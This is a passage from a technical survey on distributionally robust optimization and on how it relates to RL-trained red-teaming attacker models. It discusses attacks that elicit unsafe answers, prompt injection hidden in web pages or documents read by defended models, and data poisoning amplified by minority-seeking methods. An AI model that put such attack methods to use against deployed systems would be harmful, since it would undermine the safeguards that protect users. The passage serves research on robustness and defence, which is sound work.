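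The difference is large, but RP-DRO may have resisted noise partly because it reweighted less. Michel and colleagues ran one setting of each method and didn't match how far the weights moved. They also didn't include average-loss training, which keeps all the weights equal and so wouldn't amplify noise either.

Limited capacity is also a doubtful explanation here. The adversary had the same design as the sentiment classifier and could see the label, so it could presumably have learned to recognise mislabelled reviews and exploit them like any other group. Something else must have prevented this, such as the KL penalty or the small number of steps.

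An earlier, less favourable result indicates that learned adversaries don't always have an advantage at low levels of noise. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) trained a similar weighting network and flipped labels in an income-prediction dataset. When fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, their method and loss-based DRO performed almost equally well for women, the group they examined. Above 20%, loss-based DRO got much worse, probably because they had set it to protect any group larger than 20% of the data.

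### Extra steps for the adversary

The other experiment tested simultaneous updates. Michel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a toy problem with two domains, one much rarer than the other, and let the adversary take extra gradient steps between the classifier's updates. If a weaker adversary helps the classifier, these extra steps should reduce robust accuracy. Robust accuracy did fall as the number of steps rose, and it fell further with larger adversaries, though even the largest had only four hidden units.

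The training curves complicate this apparent direct support for the regulariser account. When both networks are linear, the game is convex-concave, so any point where training settles is a true equilibrium. Extra adversary steps therefore cannot make training settle at a worse point, but they did make it unstable, and with 100 adversary steps per classifier step it failed to converge. Plausibly, the adversary moves nearly all the weight to whichever domain is doing worse, the classifier overcorrects, and the weight swings back.

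When the adversary had hidden units, extra steps also sometimes led to worse solutions, as the regulariser account predicts. The experiment therefore shows that an adversary can update too fast for the classifier to follow. It is weaker evidence that slow updates keep the adversary away from noisy examples, because the toy task measured accuracy on two domains, not resistance to wrong labels.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) later proved, in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks can reach an approximate equilibrium if they take turns, one step each. Simultaneous steps can diverge. When one player picks x to lower xy and the other picks y to raise it, simultaneous steps spiral outwards, while alternating steps circle without settling. Michel and colleagues compared one adversary step with many, so their result doesn't show that simultaneous steps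 are better than taking turns.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list P-DRO as an example of the kind of game they study, but their convergence proof requires a network width that grows roughly with the cube of the number of training examples, far beyond what anyone would use. Convergence also would not explain why a weaker adversary can train a better model, because the equilibrium for a very wide adversary should be close to the formula's solution, which does worse.

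### Limiting the adversary on purpose

If a weaker adversary helps, a designer can deliberately limit the functions it can learn. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets and warned that more expressive ones risk fitting outliers. They described the target as "computationally-identifiable" errors, meaning those in a region that some function available to the adversary can pick out.

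Their results fit this idea closely. On the income data, where a linear model could predict race from the other features and the label with 90% accuracy, the smallest group's AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the same kind of prediction was only 61% accurate, and the worst-off group's AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.658.

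*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* offers the clearest test of adversary capacity. Its adversary takes the classifier's internal features and the label as input. It either has a limit on how much information it can use or is a linear layer with a penalty that keeps it simple. The table gives robust accuracy for the linear version. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments used for toxicity detection.

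| Training method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Conditional value at risk | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Limited adversary | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Retraining on a first model's errors | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Known groups | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

Conditional value at risk is the nearest equivalent with an unrestricted adversary, so the information limit appears to account for between 9 and 16 points. A further experiment varied only the strength of this limit. As the limit weakened, the minority group's share of the most heavily weighted examples fell back towards the unrestricted level. This is better evidence for the capacity argument than either RP-DRO experiment, because only one thing was changed and the adversary's selection of examples was measured. In red-teaming, by contrast, stronger attackers can yield stronger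 defenders.

Retraining on a first model's errors, which requires no adversary, did slightly better still. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the limited adversary clearly outperformed this method only when the training labels contained added noise.

The limit also relies on the neglected groups being simple to describe, as with a bird's background. On satellite images from later years, the linear version scored 32.3% in the worst region, against 32.4% for average-loss training. On tumour slides from new hospitals, it averaged 71.2%. This was clearly better than retraining on a first model's errors (66.3%), but within the margin of error of average-loss training (70.6%).

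### Where parametric reweighting stands

The idea of learned reweighting is still in use, but it has not become the standard method. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists it among approaches for data without demographic information. According to *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), a common strategy is now to train an ordinary model first and infer likely groups from its predictions or confidence. This requires an extra training run but avoids the instability of a two-player game.

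Other recent methods restrict the classifier instead of the adversary. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes one that corrects only a small part of a trained model's final layer. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses some group labels to guide the sample weights directly. It reports better robust accuracy than training on known groups, with fewer labels.

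In language-model training, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* limits the adversary with difficulty groups rather than a network, so the adversary can't single out one odd prompt. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also keep the restriction but drop the likelihood ratio, because their nominal distribution comes from a generator that may supply only samples, without the probabilities needed to compute a ratio.

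The most serious recent criticism concerns data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data to control how the model behaves later. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that methods which look for minority examples without group labels also amplify poisoned ones. In one case this raised the poisoning's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Removing suspected poison also removed minority examples and cut robust accuracy from 55% to 41%. A limited adversary offers no obvious protection, because poisoned examples often share a simple trigger, which is the kind of pattern such an adversary is good at finding.

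### How small a group can be

Every group in the RP-DRO experiments appears in the training data. Blond men, among the smallest groups, make up 0.85% of CelebA's training set, which is still about 850 in every 100,000 photographs. An event with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in 100,000 examples.

Even if it did, normalising within batches would keep its weight low. RP-DRO used batches of 32 pictures on CelebA, and only about 24% of such batches contain a blond man. An adversary that gave blond men all the weight whenever one appeared would give them about 24% of the total. A one-in-a-million example could get at most about 0.003%, and raising that to 24% would take batches of roughly 270,000 pictures.

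## How can an adversary propose examples that are not in the data?

A reweighting adversary can't use an input that is missing from the data, since any likelihood ratio times a probability of zero is zero. Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model's loss at x is 2x. Putting all the weight on 3 gives an expected loss of 6, the highest any weighting can give. If the model later receives a 4, its loss will be 8.

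An adversary has to generate examples to reach that 4, and something other than KL(q‖p) has to limit its choices. The methods below differ mainly in what they use to limit them.

### Moving examples at a cost

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If all the probability sits at 3 and moves to 3.1, the KL divergence is infinite, but the cost measured by squared distance is only 0.01. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built an adversary for neural networks on this measure. It maximises

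E_q[ℓ(x; θ)] − γ W(p, q)

where W(p, q) is the lowest average cost of turning p into q, and γ sets the price of movement. Since W is an average over individual moves, the adversary can solve a separate problem for each example x:

maximise over x′ the value of ℓ(x′; θ) − γ(x′ − x)²

If the loss is a·x, the slope of this expression is a − 2γ(x′ − x), which is zero when the point has moved by a/(2γ). With a = 2 and γ = 1, every point moves by 1, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 2, 3 and 4. The expected loss rises from 3 to 5 and the penalty is 1, so the adversary's score is 4. The last point, 4, is now larger than any value in the data.

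With a curved loss, the adversary moves points by different amounts, and the penalty has to curve more sharply than the loss to keep those moves finite. If the loss is x² and γ = 2, the adversary does best by doubling every x. If γ is below 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty, and the adversary gains without limit by moving points farther.

In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues drew a training example, moved its input with 15 gradient steps, and updated the model on the moved example with the original label. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as average-loss training. They proved that the average squared gradient of the robust objective falls in proportion to 1/√T over T training steps, apart from a fixed error due to solving the inner problem approximately. So the model approaches a stationary point, where small changes to its parameters no longer help, though a better model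 may exist.

The proof requires a large enough γ and a loss that varies smoothly with the input. It doesn't cover networks built from ReLU units, a common design, because their output has kinks. Finding the worst move for these networks is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

The method also guarantees that, under any distribution within transport cost ρ of the data, the expected loss is at most γρ plus the adversary's average score. In the example, this bound is 1 + 4 = 5, which equals the loss the adversary reached. Extending the guarantee from the training sample to the population adds an error term, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical uses.

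Their main image test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared the method with average-loss training and three standard kinds of adversarial training, which perturb each input within a fixed distance. All five classifiers were at least 99% accurate on unaltered test digits. The new method matched or beat the others against imperceptible perturbations but did worse than some of them against large ones. The guarantee also covers only small moves, so the method is better suited to protecting against slight changes than to discovering new kinds of input.

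This adversary has no network of its own and solves its problem from scratch for each example. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a network that learns a transport map, a function that moves any input to its worst-case position. Gradient descent updates the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss, while gradient ascent moves the training points to increase it. The network learns to reproduce these moves during the same process, so it can also move inputs that were not in the training set.

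Cheng and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to bring the gradients below a tolerance ε grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many steps. The result also covers large moves if each input has a single worst position and the gradient stays large far from it. It applies to the moved points, not to the network that imitates them. The experiments used simulated points in the plane, MNIST, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

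The tutorial *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) describes the aim as generating "adverse but plausible" outcomes. In one example, a generative model learned the daily returns of the six exchange-traded funds in a portfolio up to the end of 2024, and an adversary then changed the generated returns to hurt the portfolio. Because the loss depends on the portfolio's total return, the worst change lowers each fund's return in proportion to the share of money invested in it.

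The second strongest of four penalties gave the best results on the 2025 returns. The two weaker penalties, which allowed larger moves, did worse. The tutorial compared the penalties on the test period itself, so these results don't show that an investor could have picked the best one in advance.

### Searching over a generative model

Distance is a crude measure of plausibility. A slight change to every pixel of a photograph may cost as much as a realistic change of background. Wen and Yang therefore search over the parameters of a generative model in GAS-DRO, short for DRO with a generative ambiguity set. The main version uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from real examples and can then turn pure noise into new ones. The adversary's problem is

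maximise over ψ the value of E_q[ℓ(x; θ)], subject to J(ψ) ≤ ε

where q is the distribution of examples that the diffusion model generates with parameters ψ. J(ψ) is its error when it removes noise from the real data, and ε is now the limit on that error. A model that could generate only a few hard cases would do badly on the rest of the data and exceed the limit.

This constraint also limits KL(p‖q), up to terms that don't depend on ψ. KL(p‖q) can be finite even when q includes inputs that are not in the data, whereas KL(q‖p), which KL-based DRO limits, is infinite in that case.

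However, KL(p‖q) is a weak check on those additions. If q keeps 90% of its probability on the original distribution and puts the other 10% on nonsense, KL(p‖q) is only −log 0.9, or about 0.11. Much of the examples' plausibility must therefore come from the generator itself, which starts as a model of the real data.

GAS-DRO works as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model on the real data.
2. Generate examples and compute the predictor's loss on each. Use the loss as a reward to update the diffusion model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that discourages large updates.
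3. Raise the penalty on J if it exceeds the limit, and lower the penalty otherwise.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, generate a new dataset, train the predictor on it, and return to step 2.

Wen and Yang proved that the adversary's average shortfall from the best permitted loss shrinks as 1/√K over K inner rounds. The predictor approaches a stationary point as the numbers of inner rounds, outer rounds and generated examples increase. The proof assumes that every inner round finds the best generator for the current penalty, which a few epochs of PPO on a neural network can't ensure.

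In the main experiment, predictors trained on Californian data from 2023 and 2024 forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, which is the emissions per unit of power. They were tested on 14 other combinations of region and year, from California, Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. One of the baselines, DRAGEN, applies a Wasserstein limit to a generative model's internal codes instead of to the examples themselves.

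| Training method | Average squared error | Worst squared error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 |
| KL reweighting by formula | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 |
| Average loss, with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 |

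GAS-DRO's average error was 64% lower than that of average-loss training. Adding ordinary samples from a diffusion model, without any adversary, cut the error by 40%, which is more than half of the total improvement. The adversary then cut the remaining error by another 40%.

The best value of the limit ε was about 0.015. With a smaller limit, the generated data stayed too close to the training data to help much in other conditions. With a larger one, the predictor trained on conditions unlike any in the tests, and its error rose again.

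A larger generator helped, unlike the larger adversaries in some reweighting experiments. Halving the width of the diffusion network raised the average error to 0.0178 and the worst error to 0.0608. Size may affect the two kinds of adversary differently because a generator uses extra capacity to make its examples more realistic, whereas a reweighting adversary can use it to pick out mislabelled examples. A variational autoencoder, which needs less compute, had an average error of 0.0168, nearly as low as the full-width diffusion network's, and trained in 494 seconds.

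Wen and Yang also trained a very small classifier on MNIST and tested it on MNIST, digits from the US Postal Service, and corrupted versions of both. GAS-DRO averaged 71.5% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for DRAGEN and 62.0% for average-loss training.

### Comparing samples from two generators

GAS-DRO needs the training data and a generator with a suitable training loss. A company that buys forecasts from someone else's model may have neither. Generative DRO (GDRO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs only samples from the nominal model. It chooses a decision w, such as how much stock to order, rather than training a predictor. The adversary is a second generator with parameters ψ, which solves

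maximise over ψ the value of E_q[ℓ(w, y)], subject to S(q, p) ≤ ρ

Here y is an outcome such as tomorrow's demand, and p and q are the nominal and adversarial distributions of outcomes in the current situation. S is the Sinkhorn divergence, which starts from a smoothed transport cost:

OT(p, q) = minimum over π of E_π[‖y − y′‖²] + λ KL(π‖p⊗q)

S(p, q) = OT(p, q) − ½ OT(p, p) − ½ OT(q, q)

The plan π specifies how much probability moves from each outcome y under p to each outcome y′ under q, and p⊗q is the plan that pairs outcomes at random. The KL term, with weight λ, spreads the plan out, so the transport cost changes smoothly when the samples change. It also makes the transport cost from a distribution to itself non-zero, and the last two terms of S remove this offset. If q is p shifted by 1, as in the example with four numbers, S is exactly 1 for any λ.

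GDRO tries to keep the adversary's samples plausible by requiring them to come from the chosen family of generators and to stay close to the nominal samples. A generator of pedestrians' paths, for instance, should still produce paths that people might walk.

The algorithm draws one batch of nominal outcomes and keeps it fixed. It updates the adversary with gradient steps that raise the loss, with a penalty on S that grows whenever S exceeds ρ. It then updates the decision with a step that lowers the loss averaged over the adversary's recent versions. GDRO doesn't need reinforcement learning, because the gradients pass through the generated outcomes to ψ. The nominal model can be a black box, but the adversary's outputs must vary smoothly with its parameters.

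The convergence theorem applies when the loss is convex in the decision. Zhang and colleagues say openly that it assumes an exact solution to the adversary's problem, or one with a small enough error. Even then, the bound contains a term that more training doesn't reduce:

2L √(ρ + λ log M)

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the outcome and M is the batch size. This term is twice the paper's upper limit on how much any permitted adversary can change the expected loss. A decision that was simply optimal for the nominal samples would already satisfy a bound of that size. The theorem therefore can't show that GDRO beats ignoring the adversary, and the case for it rests on experiments.

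In one of them, a robot had to cross a space with pedestrians, and SocialGAN, a pretrained generator, predicted the pedestrians' paths. Zhang and colleagues planned 200 routes with each method and checked them against the pedestrians' real movements.

| Planning method | Collisions | Near misses | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal samples | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL reweighting | 14 | 90 | 200 |
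| Wasserstein | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| GDRO | 11 | 55 | 195 |

GDRO halved the number of collisions. KL reweighting also prevented many of them, although it could only reweight paths that SocialGAN had already produced. The two methods differed by three collisions in 200 tasks, which could easily be chance. GDRO's advantage in near misses is much clearer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested stock ordering with simulated demand, which could be unusually high in rare situations. They measured regret, the extra cost compared with ordering from samples of the true distribution. In the rare situations, regret was 22.6 for nominal samples, 26.6 for KL reweighting, 18.4 for the Wasserstein method, 15.9 for GAS-DRO and 9.0 for GDRO.

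On real retail data, the leading methods performed similarly. The average cost was 1,203 for GDRO, 1,213 for the Wasserstein method and 1,230 for nominal samples. GAS-DRO had the highest cost, 1,712, because it ordered far too much stock. It had the lowest average error in the GAS-DRO paper's own forecasting experiment, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend heavily on the task and the tuning.

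### Labels and false lessons

Reweighting uses labels that already exist, but a generated input must be given one. Sinha and colleagues put an infinite penalty on changing the label, so a moved input keeps the label it had. This works only if the move doesn't change the right answer. In the example with four numbers, if the right answer changes at 3.5, the point that moved from 3 to 4 has the wrong label.

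Something similar happened when they altered a picture of an 8 until each classifier got it wrong. Their own classifier called the result a 3, and they say its mistakes look reasonable to a human. This is a good sign for the classifier, but it also means the picture had begun to look like a 3. If the adversary went that far in training, the classifier would learn to call such pictures 8s.

A generator can instead produce the input and the answer together. In the forecasting experiment, the generated sequence has to include the value to be predicted, so there is always an answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the generator can produce a future that wouldn't follow from the past it generated. P-DRO avoids this problem by never training its classifier on generated text.

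Some tasks don't need labels. Once demand is known, the cost of an order follows by arithmetic, and a pedestrian's path determines whether the robot hits anyone. Implausible examples can still hurt performance in these tasks. The Wasserstein adversary moved the pedestrians' paths directly, without any model of how people walk. Movements that real pedestrians didn't make distorted the robot's routes. The robot missed its goal in 58 of the 200 tasks and had more collisions than with no adversary.

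None of the experiments with these methods used text. Moving a sentence a short distance is hard to define because words don't vary continuously. A small edit can also reverse the label. Deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" turns a negative review into a positive one. An adversary can move the sentence's numerical representation instead, but the new position may not correspond to any sentence.

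GDRO has a similar problem, since a small change in a language model's parameters either leaves a sampled word unchanged or replaces it with another. GAS-DRO would be easier to adapt because PPO needs only a reward for each generated example, and J could be the language model's ordinary training loss on real text. The adversary would then be a language model rewarded for writing text on which another model fails, much like the attacker in automated red-teaming.

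## Does a red-teaming language model solve the same problem?

In the usual red-teaming setup, the optimal attacker has the same formula as the optimal KL-penalised DRO adversary. But its reference distribution is a language model instead of a dataset, and it uses a judge's score instead of the loss, so it can favour quite different failures.

### How an attacker learns

The simplest arrangement trains only the attacker and keeps the defender fixed. One round goes as follows:

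1. The attacker reads an instruction, often with a goal such as getting the defender to give dangerous advice, and writes a prompt.
2. The defender answers it.
3. The judge scores the answer.
4. The training algorithm makes high-scoring prompts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

This is reinforcement learning, because the attacker learns from scores on its own attempts, without examples of correct answers. Training it requires no gradients from the defender or the judge, so the defender can be a commercial model that the developer can only query.

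An attacker that trains on the score alone can settle on one prompt that reliably works, or on gibberish that the judge misreads. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, so that the attacker maximises

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q‖m)

where q is the attacker's distribution over prompts and r(x) is the average score of the defender's answers to prompt x. The reference m is a language model, normally the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. The weight β does the job of the temperature τ in DRO.

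### Two early attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Another copy of Gopher wrote opening questions, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. Before any further training, 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply, a total of 18,444.

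One of their methods for raising this rate involved no training. It put five earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T is 0.1. This is the exponential weight from DRO, with the judge's probability in place of the loss. A question with r = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.

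Before reinforcement learning, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had worked. They used the fine-tuned model as both the starting point for training and the reference for the KL penalty. The loss weighted this penalty by α and the reward term by 1 − α. With α at 0.3, over 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions shared the premise of being invisible. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

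Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this repetition by giving the attacker many different goals. A language model generated each goal with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal. Its reward multiplied factors for success, similarity to an example attack, difference in style from its earlier attempts, and brevity, so it couldn't make up for a near-zero factor by doing well on the rest.

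The table shows their results in eliciting unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, and a higher diversity score means the attacks were less similar to one another.

| Attacker | Attack success rate (%) | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the judge's score alone | 96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
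| The same, with a reward for novelty | 69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained with generated goals and example attacks | 89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with repeated attempts and a reward for new styles | 79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates come from a general moderation classifier. Success rates were lower on the tests written for the individual goals: 15% for the attacker in the fourth row, about 3% for the attackers that made repeated attempts, and zero for the one that trained on the judge's score alone. Most of the apparent successes were thus unsafe answers, but not the kind specified in the goal. In a second task, the attacker hid instructions in material that the defender would read, such as a web page. Success in this task was measured only by the goal's own test, and training raised the rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%.

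Beutel and colleagues' objective anchors the attacker with similarity to an example attack instead of a KL term, so the attacker is tied to a particular text rather than to a distribution.

### Attackers in 2026

Many current attackers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each prompt with others written for the same goal. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes one such system, in which a model with 14 billion parameters writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The attacker's only reward is a classifier's score for each answer, 1 for success or 0 for failure.

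GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attack's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success counts +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A lone success counts +3.87. The update raises the probability of every token in the successful attacks and lowers it in the others. If all 16 fail, their rewards don't change the attacker. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than 20% in one update. The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.005.

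Tava ran this system both with a frozen defender and with co-training. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also begin with a frozen defender, but they use graded scores, so the attacker can still learn when every attempt falls short. GPT-4.1 is both the defender and the judge. One score measures how far the answer serves the harmful goal, and another measures whether the attacker's prompt is coherent and follows its assigned strategy. The attacker sometimes began to answer the harmful request itself instead of attacking, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the prompt's score to zero when its formatting showed this.

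Some attackers are trained without a KL penalty. *Red-Bandit* (2025) omits it for efficiency, so the attacker can move any distance from its initial policy.

### The same optimum

With the penalty in place, the attacker's objective is that of the penalised DRO adversary, with m in place of the nominal distribution p, r in place of the loss and β in place of τ. The algebra that gave P-DRO its target therefore turns the attacker's objective into

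−β KL(q‖q*) + β log Z

where q* = m · exp(r/β) / Z and Z = E_m[exp(r/β)]. The best attacker is q* itself, which samples each prompt in proportion to its probability under the reference times exp(reward/β).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) works through this algebra for reinforcement learning in general, and *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) proves the matching result for DRO with a hard KL limit. The closest published form for red-teaming is in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which trains an attacker towards a target that multiplies an exponential of the judge's score by a power of the reference's probability. The link between attackers and DRO is an original derivation from these results, not a published theorem about red-teaming.

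An invented example shows the formula at work. Suppose the reference writes only the following kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Probability under the reference | Average score | Optimum at β = 0.25 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.000002 |
| Request framed as fiction | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| False claim of authority | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.998 |
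| Expected score | 0.24 | | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The formula may also explain why Perez and colleagues' results changed so much between two similar penalties. If both terms of their loss were on the same scale, an α of 0.3 would correspond to a β of about 0.43, and 0.4 to 0.67. Their reward was −log(1 − r), which rises without limit as r, the judge's estimated probability of an offensive reply, approaches 1. At the lower β, the optimum makes a question with a 99% chance of an offensive reply 215 times as likely as an equally natural one with a 90% chance. At the higher β, it is only 32 times as likely.

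With Tava's β of 0.005, a success multiplies a prompt's probability by e²⁰⁰ relative to a failure, so the optimal attacker practically never writes a failing prompt. Because the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every successful prompt has a reward of exactly 1, and the successful prompts keep the proportions they had under the reference. The optimum is therefore the reference with its failures removed, and it's as varied as the reference's successes. When an attacker like this one narrows to a few patterns, as Tava found it did even against a frozen defender, the narrowing comes from the training process rather than the optimum.

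GRPO follows the objective only loosely. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective temperature from group to group. The usual estimate of the KL penalty, when differentiated on tokens that the current attacker has just sampled, gives on average the gradient of KL(m‖q) instead of KL(q‖m). Neither difference makes GRPO favor one successful attack on a request over another.

### Where the two problems part

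| | KL-penalised DRO adversary | KL-penalised attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | The training data | Prompts that a language model tends to write |
| Support | Inputs already in the data | Any text the model can produce |
| What it tries to raise | Error against a known label | A judge's score for the defender's answer |
| What the penalty protects | Resemblance to conditions in the data | Fluency and variety |
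| How it reaches the optimum | By formula, or by training on weighted data | By trial and error on its own prompts |

The reference distribution matters most. If the reference language model writes one successful kind of attack 99 times as often as another, the optimal attacker does too, regardless of how often real users write each kind. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes DRO over prompts, in which training would proceed as if prompts came from an adversarial reweighting of their actual distribution. This would require a sample of users' prompts, and the reweighting couldn't give weight to any prompt outside that sample.

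An optimal attacker does provide a guarantee about users, but a weak one. Since no distribution can beat the optimum, any distribution of prompts u satisfies

E_u[r] ≤ β log Z + β KL(u‖m)

In the example with β = 0.25, the first term is 0.39. If the users' distribution diverges from the reference by more than about 2.4, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible score, and guarantees nothing. Divergence accumulates over a text, so an average of 0.05 per word would exceed 2.4 within 50 words. Real users and a language model instructed to attack probably differ by much more than that.

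The judge also makes errors. Suppose one prompt in a thousand from the reference causes a real failure, and the judge flags all of these along with 1% of harmless answers. With a pass/fail reward and a low β, about 91% of the optimal attacker's apparent successes would be false alarms. DRO has a similar problem with mislabelled examples, but the problem is harder to fix in red-teaming by checking the data in advance, because the attacker keeps producing new text that the judge can misclassify.

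The KL penalty limits this only where the misjudged text is also improbable under the reference model. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report that toxicity classifiers give gibberish scores of around 0.2 to 0.3, enough to draw an attacker towards it. Their method samples prompts in proportion to reward, and they argue that multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability distorts this target distribution. They instead reject any prompt whose least likely tokens are too improbable and leave the other prompts' rewards unchanged.

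Lee and colleagues give an example of this distortion. Three grammatical requests for help with crimes had nearly perfect toxicity scores, but the reference gave the shortest one a log-probability of −26 and the others −83 and −88. If the reference's probability enters the target unchanged, the shortest request gets more than 10²⁴ times the weight of either of the others. Longer texts are almost always less probable, so the penalty partly measures length. Lowering β far enough to cancel that difference would let tiny differences in the judge's score, which may be errors, determine the weights.

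Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, go further and drop the reference. Their attacker hides instructions in documents that a defended model reads, and at first nearly all of its attempts fail. The KL penalty can be split into a term that compares the attacker with the reference and a reward for entropy, which measures how varied the attacker's output is. Yin and colleagues keep only the entropy reward, which is the same as a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over all strings of text. Most such strings are nonsense, and they warn that an unrestricted entropy reward produces incoherent prompts. They apply the reward only when entropy falls below a threshold.

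### Exploring and covering

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives non-zero probability to everything that has non-zero probability under the reference, so in theory it can't collapse. But those probabilities can be too small to matter. In the invented example, plain requests keep a probability of two in a million at the lower β.

Training may also stop far from the optimum. The direction of the KL divergence matters here because the attacker minimises KL(q‖q*), which is an average over its own prompts, so a kind of attack it never writes adds nothing to the sum. Suppose q* splits evenly between two kinds of successful attack, and the attacker writes only one of them. Its divergence from q* is log 2, which at Tava's β of 0.005 lowers the objective by about 0.0035, on a scale where a success is worth 1. Writing only one of a thousand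 equally good kinds would lower it by only 0.035. An attacker that finds one reliable trick early therefore has almost no incentive to look for others.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term. Maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

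The opposite divergence, KL(q*‖q), would be infinite for an attacker that missed a whole kind of attack. Michel and colleagues chose this direction for P-DRO, but it requires examples to cover, which P-DRO takes from a fixed training set. An attacker that samples its own prompts can go beyond any dataset, but it finds only the attacks it samples. Tava's attacker writes 36,864 prompts in 24 rounds, so an attack that the reference would write once in a million prompts has less than a 4% chance of appearing, unless training happens to make it more likely.

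The two directions can work in sequence. The supervised step in Perez and colleagues' method was a simple version of this. Sampling from a language model with no attack training found questions that worked, and the attacker then learned to imitate all of them. This is the same kind of training as P-DRO's reversed objective, except that it lacks the smooth weights and uses text that a language model wrote.

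Lee and colleagues developed the idea further. They first train a GFlowNet, a model that learns to sample outcomes in proportion to a reward. For each prompt it minimises

(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

where R(x) is the unnormalised target and Z is a learned constant. The error is zero for every prompt only when the attacker's distribution matches the target. Because the formula applies to any prompt, whoever wrote it, the attacker can also learn from a store of its earlier successes, so a rare one can count more than once.

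This stage was sensitive to the temperatures. Lee and colleagues therefore collect every prompt that passes thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tune the original language model to imitate them all, weighting each equally. This second stage takes under 5% of the training time. It can stop the attacker from forgetting the kinds of attack already found, but it can't discover one that the first stage missed.

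### Rewarding likely prompts

A KL penalty towards the attacker's starting point is a poor measure of whether an attack would come up in ordinary use. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (*ASTPrompter*, 2024) made likelihood part of the reward. They took the idea from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to search for the likely failures of systems such as self-driving cars.

The attacker joins an ordinary, non-toxic Reddit conversation and adds text, which the defender then continues, for three turns. The reward is a weighted sum of

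- how unsafe the defender's text is, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3;
- how unsafe the attacker's and defender's text is when read together;
- the average log-probability per token that the defender gives to the attacker's text.

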